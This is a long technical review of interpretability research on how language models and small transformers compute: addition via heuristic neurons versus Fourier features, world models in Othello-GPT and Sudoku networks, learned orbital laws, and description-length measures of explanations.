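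They then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely along the directions for the sum. They found 28, or 0.2% of the layer's neurons. These included almost all the neurons that met the same criterion for months, weekdays and hours. They set these 28 to zero in one test and all the other MLP neurons in the layer to zero in another.

| Task | Unmodified model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 |
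|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the Fourier features with its own period. For example, the output vectors of the six neurons with period 5 point in different directions on one plane. The neurons' activations weight these vectors so that their total points to the angle for the sum, and no single neuron in the group represents the answer. Ablating only the two neurons with period 2 shifts probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

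The figure of 28 neurons is compatible with the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues needed, because the two figures measure different things. The 3,200 are spread over 16 layers, whereas Feucht and colleagues kept only 28 neurons in layer 18 and left every other layer intact. Those 28 produce a representation of the sum, which the 13 later layers turn into a token. The count also depends on the threshold for inclusion, which Feucht and colleagues chose by eye. They suspect that it excluded some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 causes errors mainly when both numbers are large.

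This suggests that both accounts could be right, with a few neurons computing the sum as a set of Fourier features and many more neurons in late layers reading those features and favouring particular answers. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found about 700 neurons that account for most of the direct effect on the logits, and 84% of them come after layer 18. The labels in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* are consistent with this. For bare additions in Llama-3-8B, about 79% of the labels on the shared late neurons describe the result rather than the two numbers being added. However, the labelling procedure may inflate that share because it uses the right answer's logit only for rules about results.

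### How one neuron fits both descriptions

A neuron that activates when a sum ends in 8 is a clear example of a heuristic. Its activation is the same for 8, 18, 28 and so on, so it also repeats with a period of 10. Any pattern over the whole numbers that repeats every ten steps is a sum of cosines, and for this neuron the sum is short. If m is the sum minus 8, the activation is:

1/10 + 1/5 × [cos(36°m) + cos(72°m) + cos(108°m) + cos(144°m)] + 1/10 × cos(180°m)

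This equals 1 when the sum ends in 8 and 0 otherwise. The terms with 36, 72 and 180 degrees have periods of 10, 5 and 2, matching three of the circles. The other two terms complete several cycles in ten steps.

A smooth Fourier feature can also be translated into a last-digit rule. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a cosine with period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 8, with negative values set to zero, and the neuron raises the logits of answers in the same pattern. When Nikankin and colleagues' procedure ranks the prompts, the sums ending in 8 rank highest, so it labels the neuron "ends in 8" with a perfect match. But the neuron also activates at 81% of its maximum for sums ending in 7 or 9, which the label omits. The procedure therefore can't distinguish a sharp last-digit rule from a smooth Fourier feature, though the full activation pattern can.

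The Fourier description can be shorter than a list of heuristics. Ten neurons for the ten possible last digits take up ten entries in the list. The Fourier account describes them as one circle with ten starting points, and a single formula generates them all. It is shorter only if the neurons follow the formula closely.

Other rules fit the Fourier account less easily. Neuron 12439 has a range of 150 to 180. If it had a period of 100, it would also activate between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280, so it must use the straight-line part of the helix, a longer period or something else. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that some of the Llama3-8B neurons in the earlier study look different from those they found in GPT-J.

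The evidence on remainder rules fits the Fourier account better. A model that relies on base-10 periods should have neurons for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, but there is no reason to expect any for 7 or 9. Arora and colleagues found roughly this pattern. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports a similar result using circular probes, which predict each digit of a number from its position on a circle. In Llama 3 8B, the probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in base 10 and 67% of the time in base 5. In the other bases from 2 to 14, they succeeded at most 16% of the time.

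Because of this overlap, the same findings can support either reading. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical essay, cites Nikankin and colleagues alongside Kantamneni and Tegmark as evidence that large models represent numbers on several circles. It treats such circuits as a sound and general way to add, although Nikankin and colleagues concluded that their models have no such algorithm.

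### Rough sizes, last digits and carries

A third description concerns how Claude 3.5 Haiku, released by Anthropic in 2024, adds two numbers. As Baeumel and colleagues summarise it, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer and another determines its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum near 92. The second combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, as in a memorised table of one-digit sums, and favours answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method, including carrying the one.

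Neither pathway determines the answer alone, so each is a set of heuristics. But the model combines the two in a regular way, and they correspond fairly well to the helix. The helix's line and long periods give the rough size, while periods 2, 5 and 10 give the last digit. Neither description needs an explicit carry, because the size estimate already includes the contribution of the last digits.

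In the school method, by contrast, a carry has to pass from one column to the next. Baeumel and colleagues used their digit circuits to test for this in Llama3-8B. They ran 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activations of the units-digit neurons with those from 347 + 415, which is 762. If these neurons also transmitted the carry, the answer should become 582. On average over 200 such pairs, the probability rose most for answers like 572, which have the new units digit but the old tens digit. They conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carrying.

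This experiment could also help distinguish a digit account from a Fourier account. Suppose the neurons for the units hold periods 2, 5 and 10, and the rest of the model still represents a size close to 578. The model should then output the nearest number ending in 2, which is 582, four away. Independent digit circuits would produce 572. The two accounts make the same prediction whenever the old and new last digits differ by less than five, so sorting the pairs by that difference would provide a cleaner test than averaging over all of them.

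*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) uses linear probes to trace when information becomes available across the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probes detect carries with almost perfect accuracy by layer 19 and identify the sum at about the same depth, but they can read the separate digits of the answer reliably only after about layer 28. This order may not count against column-by-column addition, even though that method should produce the digits first, because each probe for the sum only had to choose within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, where identifying the sum amounts to identifying its last digit. Probes also can't establish whether the model uses the information they detect.

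### Predicting errors

An account of the mechanism should predict which wrong answers a model gives. The table shows how a simplified version of the Clock scores several answers to 71 + 87. This version uses circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, weights them equally, and leaves out the straight line.

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
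| 157 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 153 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 148 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 58 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The wrong answers hardest to distinguish from 58 are off by 10 or by 100, and the line or a longer period is needed to rule them out. GPT-J's errors fit this well. When it gives a wrong number as the answer to an addition problem, the number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether the model simply fails to carry. If it did, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to more than 10, but they found no such effect. A missing or weak signal about the hundreds would also explain the tendency to add 100 to the sum in Feucht and colleagues' replacement experiments.

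Levy and Geva found the same pattern in a harder task. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affect only one digit of the answer. This rules out a mechanism that adds noisy quantities along a single line, which would mostly produce near misses, such as 157 or 159 instead of 158. A bag of heuristics could still explain the errors, because a weak range rule combined with an intact last-digit rule would also turn 158 into 148 or 168.

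To separate the two, researchers would have to predict which individual problems a model gets wrong. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to this than the other studies in *The Shape of Addition*, which examines Qwen3-4B as it adds three ten-digit numbers and writes the answer one digit at a time. They propose that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry into the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to 1. A small amount of noise wouldn't change that carry, but if the estimate were 1.98, the same noise could easily raise the carry to 2.

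Wen and colleagues report that this model accurately predicts how errors vary with the estimated carry, with most errors occurring when the estimate is close to a whole number. This supports the view that a compact but noisy procedure can produce the errors that others attribute to missing rules. The result comes from a network that writes one digit at a time and from sums of three numbers, so it provides little direct evidence about how Llama3-8B adds two numbers in one step.

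### Steering the answer

If the model reads the sum from Fourier features, then setting those features to another number should change the answer to match. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to find the features, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. On average the answers moved to the intended targets, even though the probes had never been trained on these tasks. But they had to multiply the strength of the features by 10. Results for single prompts were also uneven, and the intervention largely failed for "three months after January".

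The strength of the steering required suggests that the features are only part of what later layers use. In the same study, Feucht and colleagues replaced the values along all 16 directions they had found for the sum. At normal strength, this changed the answer to an addition as predicted 96.6% of the time, so those directions seem to contain something that the Fourier probes miss. Repeating the steering at normal strength with directions chosen for their effect on the answer would show whether the missing part is also periodic.

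Levy and Geva had more modest success with numbers the model only had to repeat. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated its circular representation of one digit by half a turn. Doing this to the tens digit, for example, should change 375 into 325. The output was exactly right in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close in about half. A comparable change along a straight line produced the exact number less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but changing one doesn't give precise control of the number.

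These interventions don't directly compare the Fourier account with the heuristic one. To compare them, researchers could change one Fourier feature in the middle layers and predict, from the features alone, how each late neuron's activation should shift. If the late neurons read from a common representation, the predictions should hold for hundreds of them at once. An unordered collection of heuristics gives no reason to expect this.

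### Transfer to new tasks

The reuse of the 28 neurons for months and hours is strong evidence that these tasks share an addition step. Even when the model gave the wrong final answer to questions like "twenty months after October", moving the relevant values into an addition prompt produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

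Weekdays are less orderly. To predict the results, Feucht and colleagues had to assume that Monday is 5 in one experiment and Saturday is 0 in another, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The 28 neurons clearly matter for weekdays, but the account of what they compute is incomplete.

Transfer of this kind also doesn't show how the model computes the sum. If it converts August into 8 before adding, any mechanism that can add 6 and 8, including a bag of heuristics, will work for months. Transfer to larger numbers would be more informative, because an algorithm should apply the same steps to them. Early evidence from GPT-J points against such transfer, because the model's number vectors change abruptly at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this to mean that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space, and they limited their study to smaller numbers.

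Success on unfamiliar problems doesn't show that the rules are parts of one algorithm either. Levy and Geva note that Llama 3 8B adds seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, although there are around 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than its training data could contain. The model therefore can't be relying on a memorised table of whole problems, but it could still be using heuristics about ranges and last digits, which also apply to problems it has never seen.

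### Fitting the neurons with fewer numbers

If the heuristics are parts of one algorithm, a short formula should predict how each neuron responds. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this on 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. The model can answer 80% of the prompts correctly using these neurons while every other neuron is held at its average value. For each of the 4,587 neurons, they fitted a formula made up of a, b, a + b and cosines of all three with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

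The formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, compared with 4,096 weights on the neuron's input. When the researchers replaced the real inputs to these neurons with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance. This is the best available evidence that a common structure underlies thousands of individual rules. But the formula still needs about 124,000 fitted numbers across all the neurons, and it does not account for the other quarter of the performance. It also describes only what activates the neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the neurons' effects on the logits are periodic too, but too complex for simple trigonometric functions to describe.

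Repeating the exercise in Llama3-8B would address the dispute most directly, because researchers could apply it to the same neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled. They could compare the helix formula with an equally long list of heuristics and see which better predicts the activations on numbers not used in the fitting.

### Multiplication and division

Almost all the evidence for an algorithm concerns addition. Baeumel and colleagues also studied subtraction, but not multiplication or division. They found that the units, tens and hundreds circuits for subtraction share only 9% to 20% of their top neurons with those for addition. Feucht and colleagues asked only about later months and times, not earlier ones. The helix performs worse than PCA when GPT-J multiplies by 1.5 or divides by 5, so numbers on circles don't explain these operations nearly as well as they explain addition.

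There is a mathematical reason to expect this. On these circles, adding two numbers adds their angles, so the same short formula works for every pair. Multiplication has no equally simple rule. The last digit of a product still depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model could combine a table of one-digit products with a rough estimate of size. In division, the last digits of the two numbers don't determine the last digit of the quotient. For example, 24 ÷ 4 is 6, but 84 ÷ 4 is 21. A model that has to give the quotient in one step may therefore need more rules, and less regular ones.

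A different training set might still produce a more orderly mechanism. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers with a space before each digit of the answer. It learned to represent the carry explicitly at those spaces. The paper suggests that large language models lack such a representation because their training data didn't require systematic carrying. A bag of heuristics remains the most detailed account of multiplication and division in the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, and no one has yet shown that a shorter account fits.

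## Checking whether the finding holds beyond arithmetic

Board games are a cleaner test than arithmetic because their rules are known exactly and researchers can train a network on a game alone. Much of this work uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

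### How Othello-GPT keeps track of the board

Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, in 2023. They trained it on lists of random legal moves to predict which move could come next, without showing it the board or the rules. In *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, Maar (2025) found that the model's top prediction is illegal only 0.007% of the time.

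*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence that OthelloGPT tracks the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong more than 20% of the time, but probes that were small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4, and changing the activations along the probes' directions changed the predicted moves. To look for a second copy of the board, Singh and colleagues removed the probes' directions and trained new probes, which did no better than chance.

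In outline, the network follows a compact plan of working out the board and then the legal moves. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes this as a kind of modularity, with many early circuits computing one model of the board and many later circuits using it. But this outline leaves out how the network carries out either step.

In July 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues reported that OthelloGPT, a network trained on Othello moves, uses many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. One neuron they decoded marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The opponent here is the player who just moved. If their new disc on A4 trapped B4 and C4 against their disc on D4, all three squares now hold their discs. But the neuron doesn't check the colours. The move may have trapped discs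 in another direction and left B4 and C4 unchanged, so the rule is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it.

Other neurons detect the patterns that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, one for each possible combination of starting square, direction and length of line. Lin and colleagues found neurons that detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. They couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules, but their best guess was that the network uses a bag of heuristics.

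Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron activates from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced neurons like these with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

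They also ablated the neurons for one pattern at a time, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. On average, the move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points when that line made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when a different line did, so the neurons respond to particular lines and not just particular squares. But the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in only 29% of the positions, so other parts of the network must support the same moves.

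As with arithmetic, the result depends on what counts as a part. A thesis by Zhang looked for rules describing features that separately trained networks extract from a transformer trained on a game. With one method of extraction, 58.1% of the features in layer 0 matched a readable rule almost perfectly, but only 1.8% did in layer 5. Singh and colleagues, who studied neurons and accepted a looser match, found their clearest rules in layers 5 and 6. Zhang attributes most of the unexplained features to a lack of suitable terms for describing game positions, not to rules too complicated for a decision tree. A richer vocabulary might therefore reveal more rules.

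### Whether the Othello rules share a recipe

For a bachelor's thesis project, Maar tested single-neuron rules more strictly. The rules specify when discs should flip, for example when one disc lies on a diagonal between the new disc and a disc on C2. For each move, Maar kept the neurons whose rules applied, set all the other MLP neurons to their averages, and checked whether the network still flipped the same discs. The network did no better than with all MLP neurons set to their averages, except in later layers, where Maar had kept many neurons.

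Maar considers this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out readable rules, and warns that the test covered only one set of rules and that the code may contain a bug. Even if the result holds, it doesn't make a compact algorithm more likely, because rules spread over several neurons could be just as numerous and harder to list.

Maar also found signs of more regularity. Attention heads seem to copy each disc's colour from previous moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This single description matches the attention layers' output on the colour of occupied squares 82% of the time.

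Readers of the report by Lin and colleagues replied that a transformer may have few alternatives to local rules. A programmer would keep one board and update it after every move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it can't simply reuse the finished board from the previous move. If the board after move 20 is complete in layer 5, the network can't read it until layer 6 when processing move 21, which is too late to help complete the next board in layer 5. The network also has no loop that applies one check to each square in turn, so it has to check all the squares at once, using separate neurons for different places on the board.

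A long list of local rules may therefore be what an algorithm looks like on a parallel machine. Even an ordinary program that finds legal moves with a few nested loops performs a long series of local checks when it runs. All 1,036 patterns for legal moves follow from one sentence: start from any square, go in any of eight directions, and find one to six opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. If the neurons followed this rule closely, the bag of heuristics would have a short description, like the 208 overlapping neurons in the earlier hypothetical network.

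*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on the number of components. In small networks trained on modular addition, continued training with a penalty on complexity increased the number of components by spreading the same computation over many equivalent ones.

Othello-GPT's rules appear to be less regular than the recipe. Lin and colleagues found that the A4 rule doesn't carry over to shifted positions on the board, and the ablations by Singh and colleagues worked less well for the 12 squares around the centre. Researchers could measure regularity by shifting each decoded rule to every place where it fits, looking for a matching neuron, and counting the exceptions. The number of exceptions largely determines how long a complete explanation has to be.

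### A more regular network for Sudoku

A network trained on Sudoku is much closer to a short recipe. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles, each written as the sequence of steps a solving program took. The transformer completely solves 97.5% of new puzzles.

Linear probes identified the digit in a given Sudoku cell only 80% of the time. But in the middle layers, they detected with perfect accuracy whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box. When the researchers changed the activations to indicate that a digit was already present, the network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. The network thus organises its information by row, column and box, which are the units the rules of Sudoku apply to.

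In the last layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that detect when only one digit remains possible for a cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two. By this point, the network has ranked the correct digit first among the cell's nine options in 98.8% of cases. Such a neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by about 3, which in effect selects the cell to fill next. Ablating it reduced the probability of the correct move by 0.59 on average and left other cells almost unaffected.

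One sentence describes all 91 neurons, but it covers only the simplest kind of deduction, not the harder deductions or guesses that many puzzles require. Training on a systematic program's steps may also have made the network more orderly. Othello-GPT, by contrast, learned from random moves and had to reconstruct the board without written intermediate steps.

### Casper's challenge

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a small transformer and challenged others to find the function he had trained it to compute. The function takes a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1, so a black-and-white image of 113 by 113 points can show all of it. The network gets 98.6% of the points right.

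Two researchers explained most of the network's behaviour. The network assigns learned values to both numbers, adds them in two different ways, and answers 1 if both totals exceed a threshold. This explanation consists mainly of four lists of 114 values and agrees with the network on 91.5% of the inputs. In another test, the researchers randomised everything in the network's intermediate vector that they considered irrelevant, and the network still labelled about 94% of the inputs correctly.

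They didn't find Casper's function, and they argued that nobody could recover it from the network. They thought the network had memorised the shapes in the image and filled in the gaps by interpolation. Casper accepted the solution with a caveat. Another researcher later argued that the network follows a coherent procedure, colouring each row of the image according to one of six patterns. In that account, four of the 1,024 neurons are enough to match 98.7% of the network's answers.

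The case shows that a network can fail to learn the intended function and still have a fairly short explanation. The explanation consists of 456 values, plus corrections for the inputs where those values give the wrong output, while the network's MLP alone has more than 260,000 weights.

### Models trained on planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report a more striking failure to learn the expected law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which should be proportional to m₁m₂/r², and then searched for a formula that fit its predictions.

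The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't contain the distance r. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same search to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law in all five samples. They conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal heuristics. Their evidence is indirect, because it concerns the model's behaviour after further training on a new task. They didn't identify any rules inside the network.

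Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello models further, on small sets of boards with arbitrary yes-or-no labels. The models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. This is compatible with the accurate board probes, because a network can represent the whole board and still learn new tasks mainly from the features that matter for its original task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure on orbits to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The network started with an unrelated random vector for each bin and had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear readout of the coordinates from the trained vectors reached an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't compute accurate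 distances or forces.

Liu and colleagues gave new transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that errors wouldn't build up. What the networks represented then depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

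A network seems to compute the force, as Newton would, when given two positions, and to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, when given 100. Its predictions are more accurate with 100. A researcher who looked only for the force could mistake ellipse fitting, which is also a compact method, for a collection of heuristics. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes alone and used a simpler simulation, so their result doesn't establish that the original model was fitting ellipses.

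### Comparing quantities and evaluating logic

For general language models, the clearest new case on the side of heuristics is a study of measurements. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The answer depends on the sum of two differences:

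margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r is the number and s is the size of the unit. In the example, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is larger. The models were accurate when the margin was large but much less accurate when it was close to zero.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict which answer a model prefers. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, the margin explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while a formula based only on the directions of the two differences explained 76%. This is strong evidence against an exact comparison, because if the model always firmly preferred the right answer, the margin should explain about 75% of the variation, assuming evenly spread margins.

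Their causal experiment is less decisive. They replaced the parts of the activations that correspond to the two differences with values from other questions, and the answers tended to change as predicted. But the predictions came from adding the two differences exactly, so the result also fits a precise method that fails only for close comparisons. In any case, two heuristic cues account for much of the behaviour, so an approximate description can be very short.

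Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a more structured process. They gave four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". They ablated different parts of the prompt at each layer and found that the facts matter mainly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the final question in late layers. Information collects at the tokens that end each part, and specialised attention heads look up the truth values. The same order appeared in all four models, for 11 kinds of logical rule, and when the expression came before the facts.

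This establishes when and where the models process each part, but not how they combine the truth values. A bag of heuristics could combine them within each stage. Chen and colleagues also analysed only pairs of prompts with opposite answers where the model had answered both correctly. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs, and Mistral-7B did so in only 35%, so many of its correct pairs may have been lucky guesses.

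Some researchers expect this mix of order and untidiness to persist. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on language models and linguistics, considers it unlikely that anyone will find a mechanism neat enough to recognise as a classical linguistic algorithm. It also warns that overly flexible interpretation methods can find structure that isn't there.

### Heuristics and overall ability

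Almost all these findings concern answers a network produces in a single pass through its layers, mostly in models with at most a few billion parameters. The leading systems of 2026 solve olympiad problems and prove new theorems, but they usually do so by writing long chains of steps, running code and checking their results, which takes thousands of passes. Sasaki and colleagues limited their study to short answers partly because a reasoning model may spread the relevant information over many generated tokens.

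A model can carry out an exact algorithm over many passes even if each pass relies on heuristics. Adding two long numbers on paper involves only 200 different steps, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. A model that gets all 200 right, even if it uses heuristics to do so, can add numbers of any length as long as it keeps its place. The algorithm is then in the sequence of written steps, so a researcher who examined only one pass wouldn't find it. But the written steps may be misleading, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its answer, as Chen and colleagues note.

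Long solutions require either very reliable steps or a way to correct mistakes. If each of 1,000 steps is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the whole solution is right only 37% of the time. At 99.999% per step, this rises to 99%. With external checks, a much less reliable model can reach a similar success rate. If one attempt in 100 yields a valid proof and a proof checker can identify it, 500 independent attempts will include at least one valid proof more than 99% of the time. The proof that passes the check is certain to be valid, but its validity is little evidence of how the model found it.

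Reliable performance is therefore only limited evidence that a network uses a compact mechanism. Success on unfamiliar problems rules out a stored table of whole answers, as it did for addition, but a network has room for a great many rules. Even Othello-GPT takes up 400 million bits at 16 bits per parameter. Its tiny error rate could come from either a regular set of rules or a large, irregular one.

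Where a model makes errors is more informative than how often it makes them. Sasaki and colleagues learned most from close comparisons, where the number and the unit favour different answers. For Othello-GPT, the equivalent would be positions where shortcuts such as the A4 rule give the wrong result. A bag of heuristics should fail more often on those positions than on others of similar length, especially when several of its rules are wrong at once, while an exact algorithm should do equally well on both.

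## Measuring the full length of an explanation

A two-part code measures description length by adding the length of an explanation to the length of its corrections. The explanation is shorter than the behaviour it explains only if the two together take fewer bits than a plain table of the network's answers.

### The corrections to "the model adds correctly"

For the 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, a plain table of a model's answers takes about 76,000 bits. The obvious short explanation is that the model adds correctly, which takes a few hundred bits as a program. But the model makes mistakes, and the table includes them. The corrections therefore have to identify the questions the model gets wrong and give its wrong answers. For a model with m mistakes, they take

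log₂(number of ways to choose m questions from 10,000) + m × log₂ 198

bits, because each wrong answer is one of the 198 other numbers from 0 to 198.

Llama3.1-8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark found to be 98.0% accurate, makes 200 mistakes. Identifying those 200 questions takes about 1,400 bits, about half what it would take to list their positions one by one, because their order doesn't matter. The wrong answers take 7.63 bits each, or about 1,500 bits, so the corrections come to about 2,900 bits. GPT-J is 80.5% accurate and makes 1,950 mistakes. Its corrections take about 7,100 bits for the questions and 14,900 for the answers, or 22,000 in total.

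These figures assume that every wrong answer is a number in the right range and that the mistakes have no pattern. But almost three quarters of GPT-J's wrong numbers are off by exactly 10. A code that uses the frequencies of these errors needs about 3.5 bits per wrong answer instead of 7.6, which reduces the corrections from 22,000 bits to about 14,000. A sentence about errors of 10 takes far fewer bits than the 8,000 it saves, so it belongs in the explanation.

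The same accounting works for an explanation that predicts probabilities. If it gives the model's actual answer a probability of p, the correction takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and about 10 bits for 0.001. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that the length of the shortest program for an output is at most the combined length of a fixed decoder, a description of the probabilities and this correction, plus a small constant. A two-part code therefore gives an upper limit, and a shorter explanation may exist even if the code is long.

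### What a list of neurons would cost

Nikankin and colleagues labelled roughly 2,900 neurons in Llama3-8B. At the earlier figure of about 23 bits per rule, listing them takes about 68,000 bits, of which the strengths account for 23,000. That makes the list almost as long as the table of answers, before any corrections.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it gives each neuron a single strength, as if the neuron raised all the answers it favours by the same amount. If each neuron needs a separate 8-bit number for its effect on each of the 199 possible answers, the list grows to 4.6 million bits. A working version would also need the unlabelled neurons and the attention heads that fetch the two numbers.

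As an explanation of the answers, the list is far worse than "the model adds correctly" with 2,900 bits of corrections. But that statement and its corrections don't help predict what any neuron does. A record of 3,200 activations on each of 10,000 questions takes 256 million bits at 8 bits per activation, and a good list of rules could shorten it considerably. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to 4,587 neurons in GPT-J has 124,000 numbers, which take about a million bits at 8 bits each. That is 13 times as long as the table of answers but only 1/300 as long as the input weights of the same neurons. Whether an explanation counts as short therefore depends on whether it is supposed to replace the answers, the activations or the weights.

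Corrections can also use up most of an apparent saving. The 456 values that solve Casper's challenge take about 3,600 bits at 8 bits each. Identifying the 8.5% of inputs where they give the wrong output takes another 5,400 bits. The total of 9,000 bits is only 30% shorter than the black-and-white image of the network's answers, which takes one bit for each of its 12,769 points.

### The complete package

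*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper from 2026, applies this accounting to explanations that have to work without the original model. Such an explanation must accept inputs, produce outputs and allow someone to check it, all without running the network. Its length then includes the complete package:

- the rule itself
- decoders and adapters, which translate between the rule's terms and the model's inputs and outputs
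- selectors, which determine which rule applies to which inputs
- corrections for the cases the rule gets wrong
- a certificate that the package is right

A short explanation can omit much of the computation it depends on. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, but their experiment left all the other layers intact. A complete explanation would have to include those layers or something shorter that performs the same function.

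The paper's central proof concerns a finite list of inputs and outputs, called a trace. In outline, it works as follows:

1. An exact package produces the right output for every input in the trace.
2. A short, fixed program can therefore run the package on each input and reproduce the whole trace. Together they form a simulator of the model's behaviour.
3. No simulator can be shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour.
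4. The package can therefore be shorter than that program by at most a constant, which covers the fixed program and the details of the coding.

Most of this follows from the definition of a package, and the theorem is weaker than the title may suggest. It compares the package with the shortest program that behaves like the network, and that program may be far shorter than the network itself. For the 10,000 additions, an adding program with 2,900 bits of corrections reproduces every answer Llama3.1-8B gives, and it is tens of millions of times shorter than the model's 128 billion bits. The theorem allows this because it rules out only savings that come from omitting some of the network's behavior.

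The experiments, on a variety of models, found large gaps between the apparent length of explanations and their length with the omitted parts included. An explanation with such a gap can still be true. A researcher who can keep running the network may not need a separate adapter, in which case the shorter length fairly measures what they have to read. The longer length matters when someone presents the explanation as a replacement for the network.

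*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and allowing a few errors can make an explanation much shorter. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* notes that one input feature is sometimes enough to determine a function's output 99% of the time, while sets of features that always determine it generally have to be much larger. The complete-package paper counts an approximate explanation as a real saving only when the list of disagreements, the selector or the adapter is simple. That is reasonable for someone who needs every answer to be correct, but someone who can tolerate a 2% error rate doesn't need the 2,900 bits of corrections.

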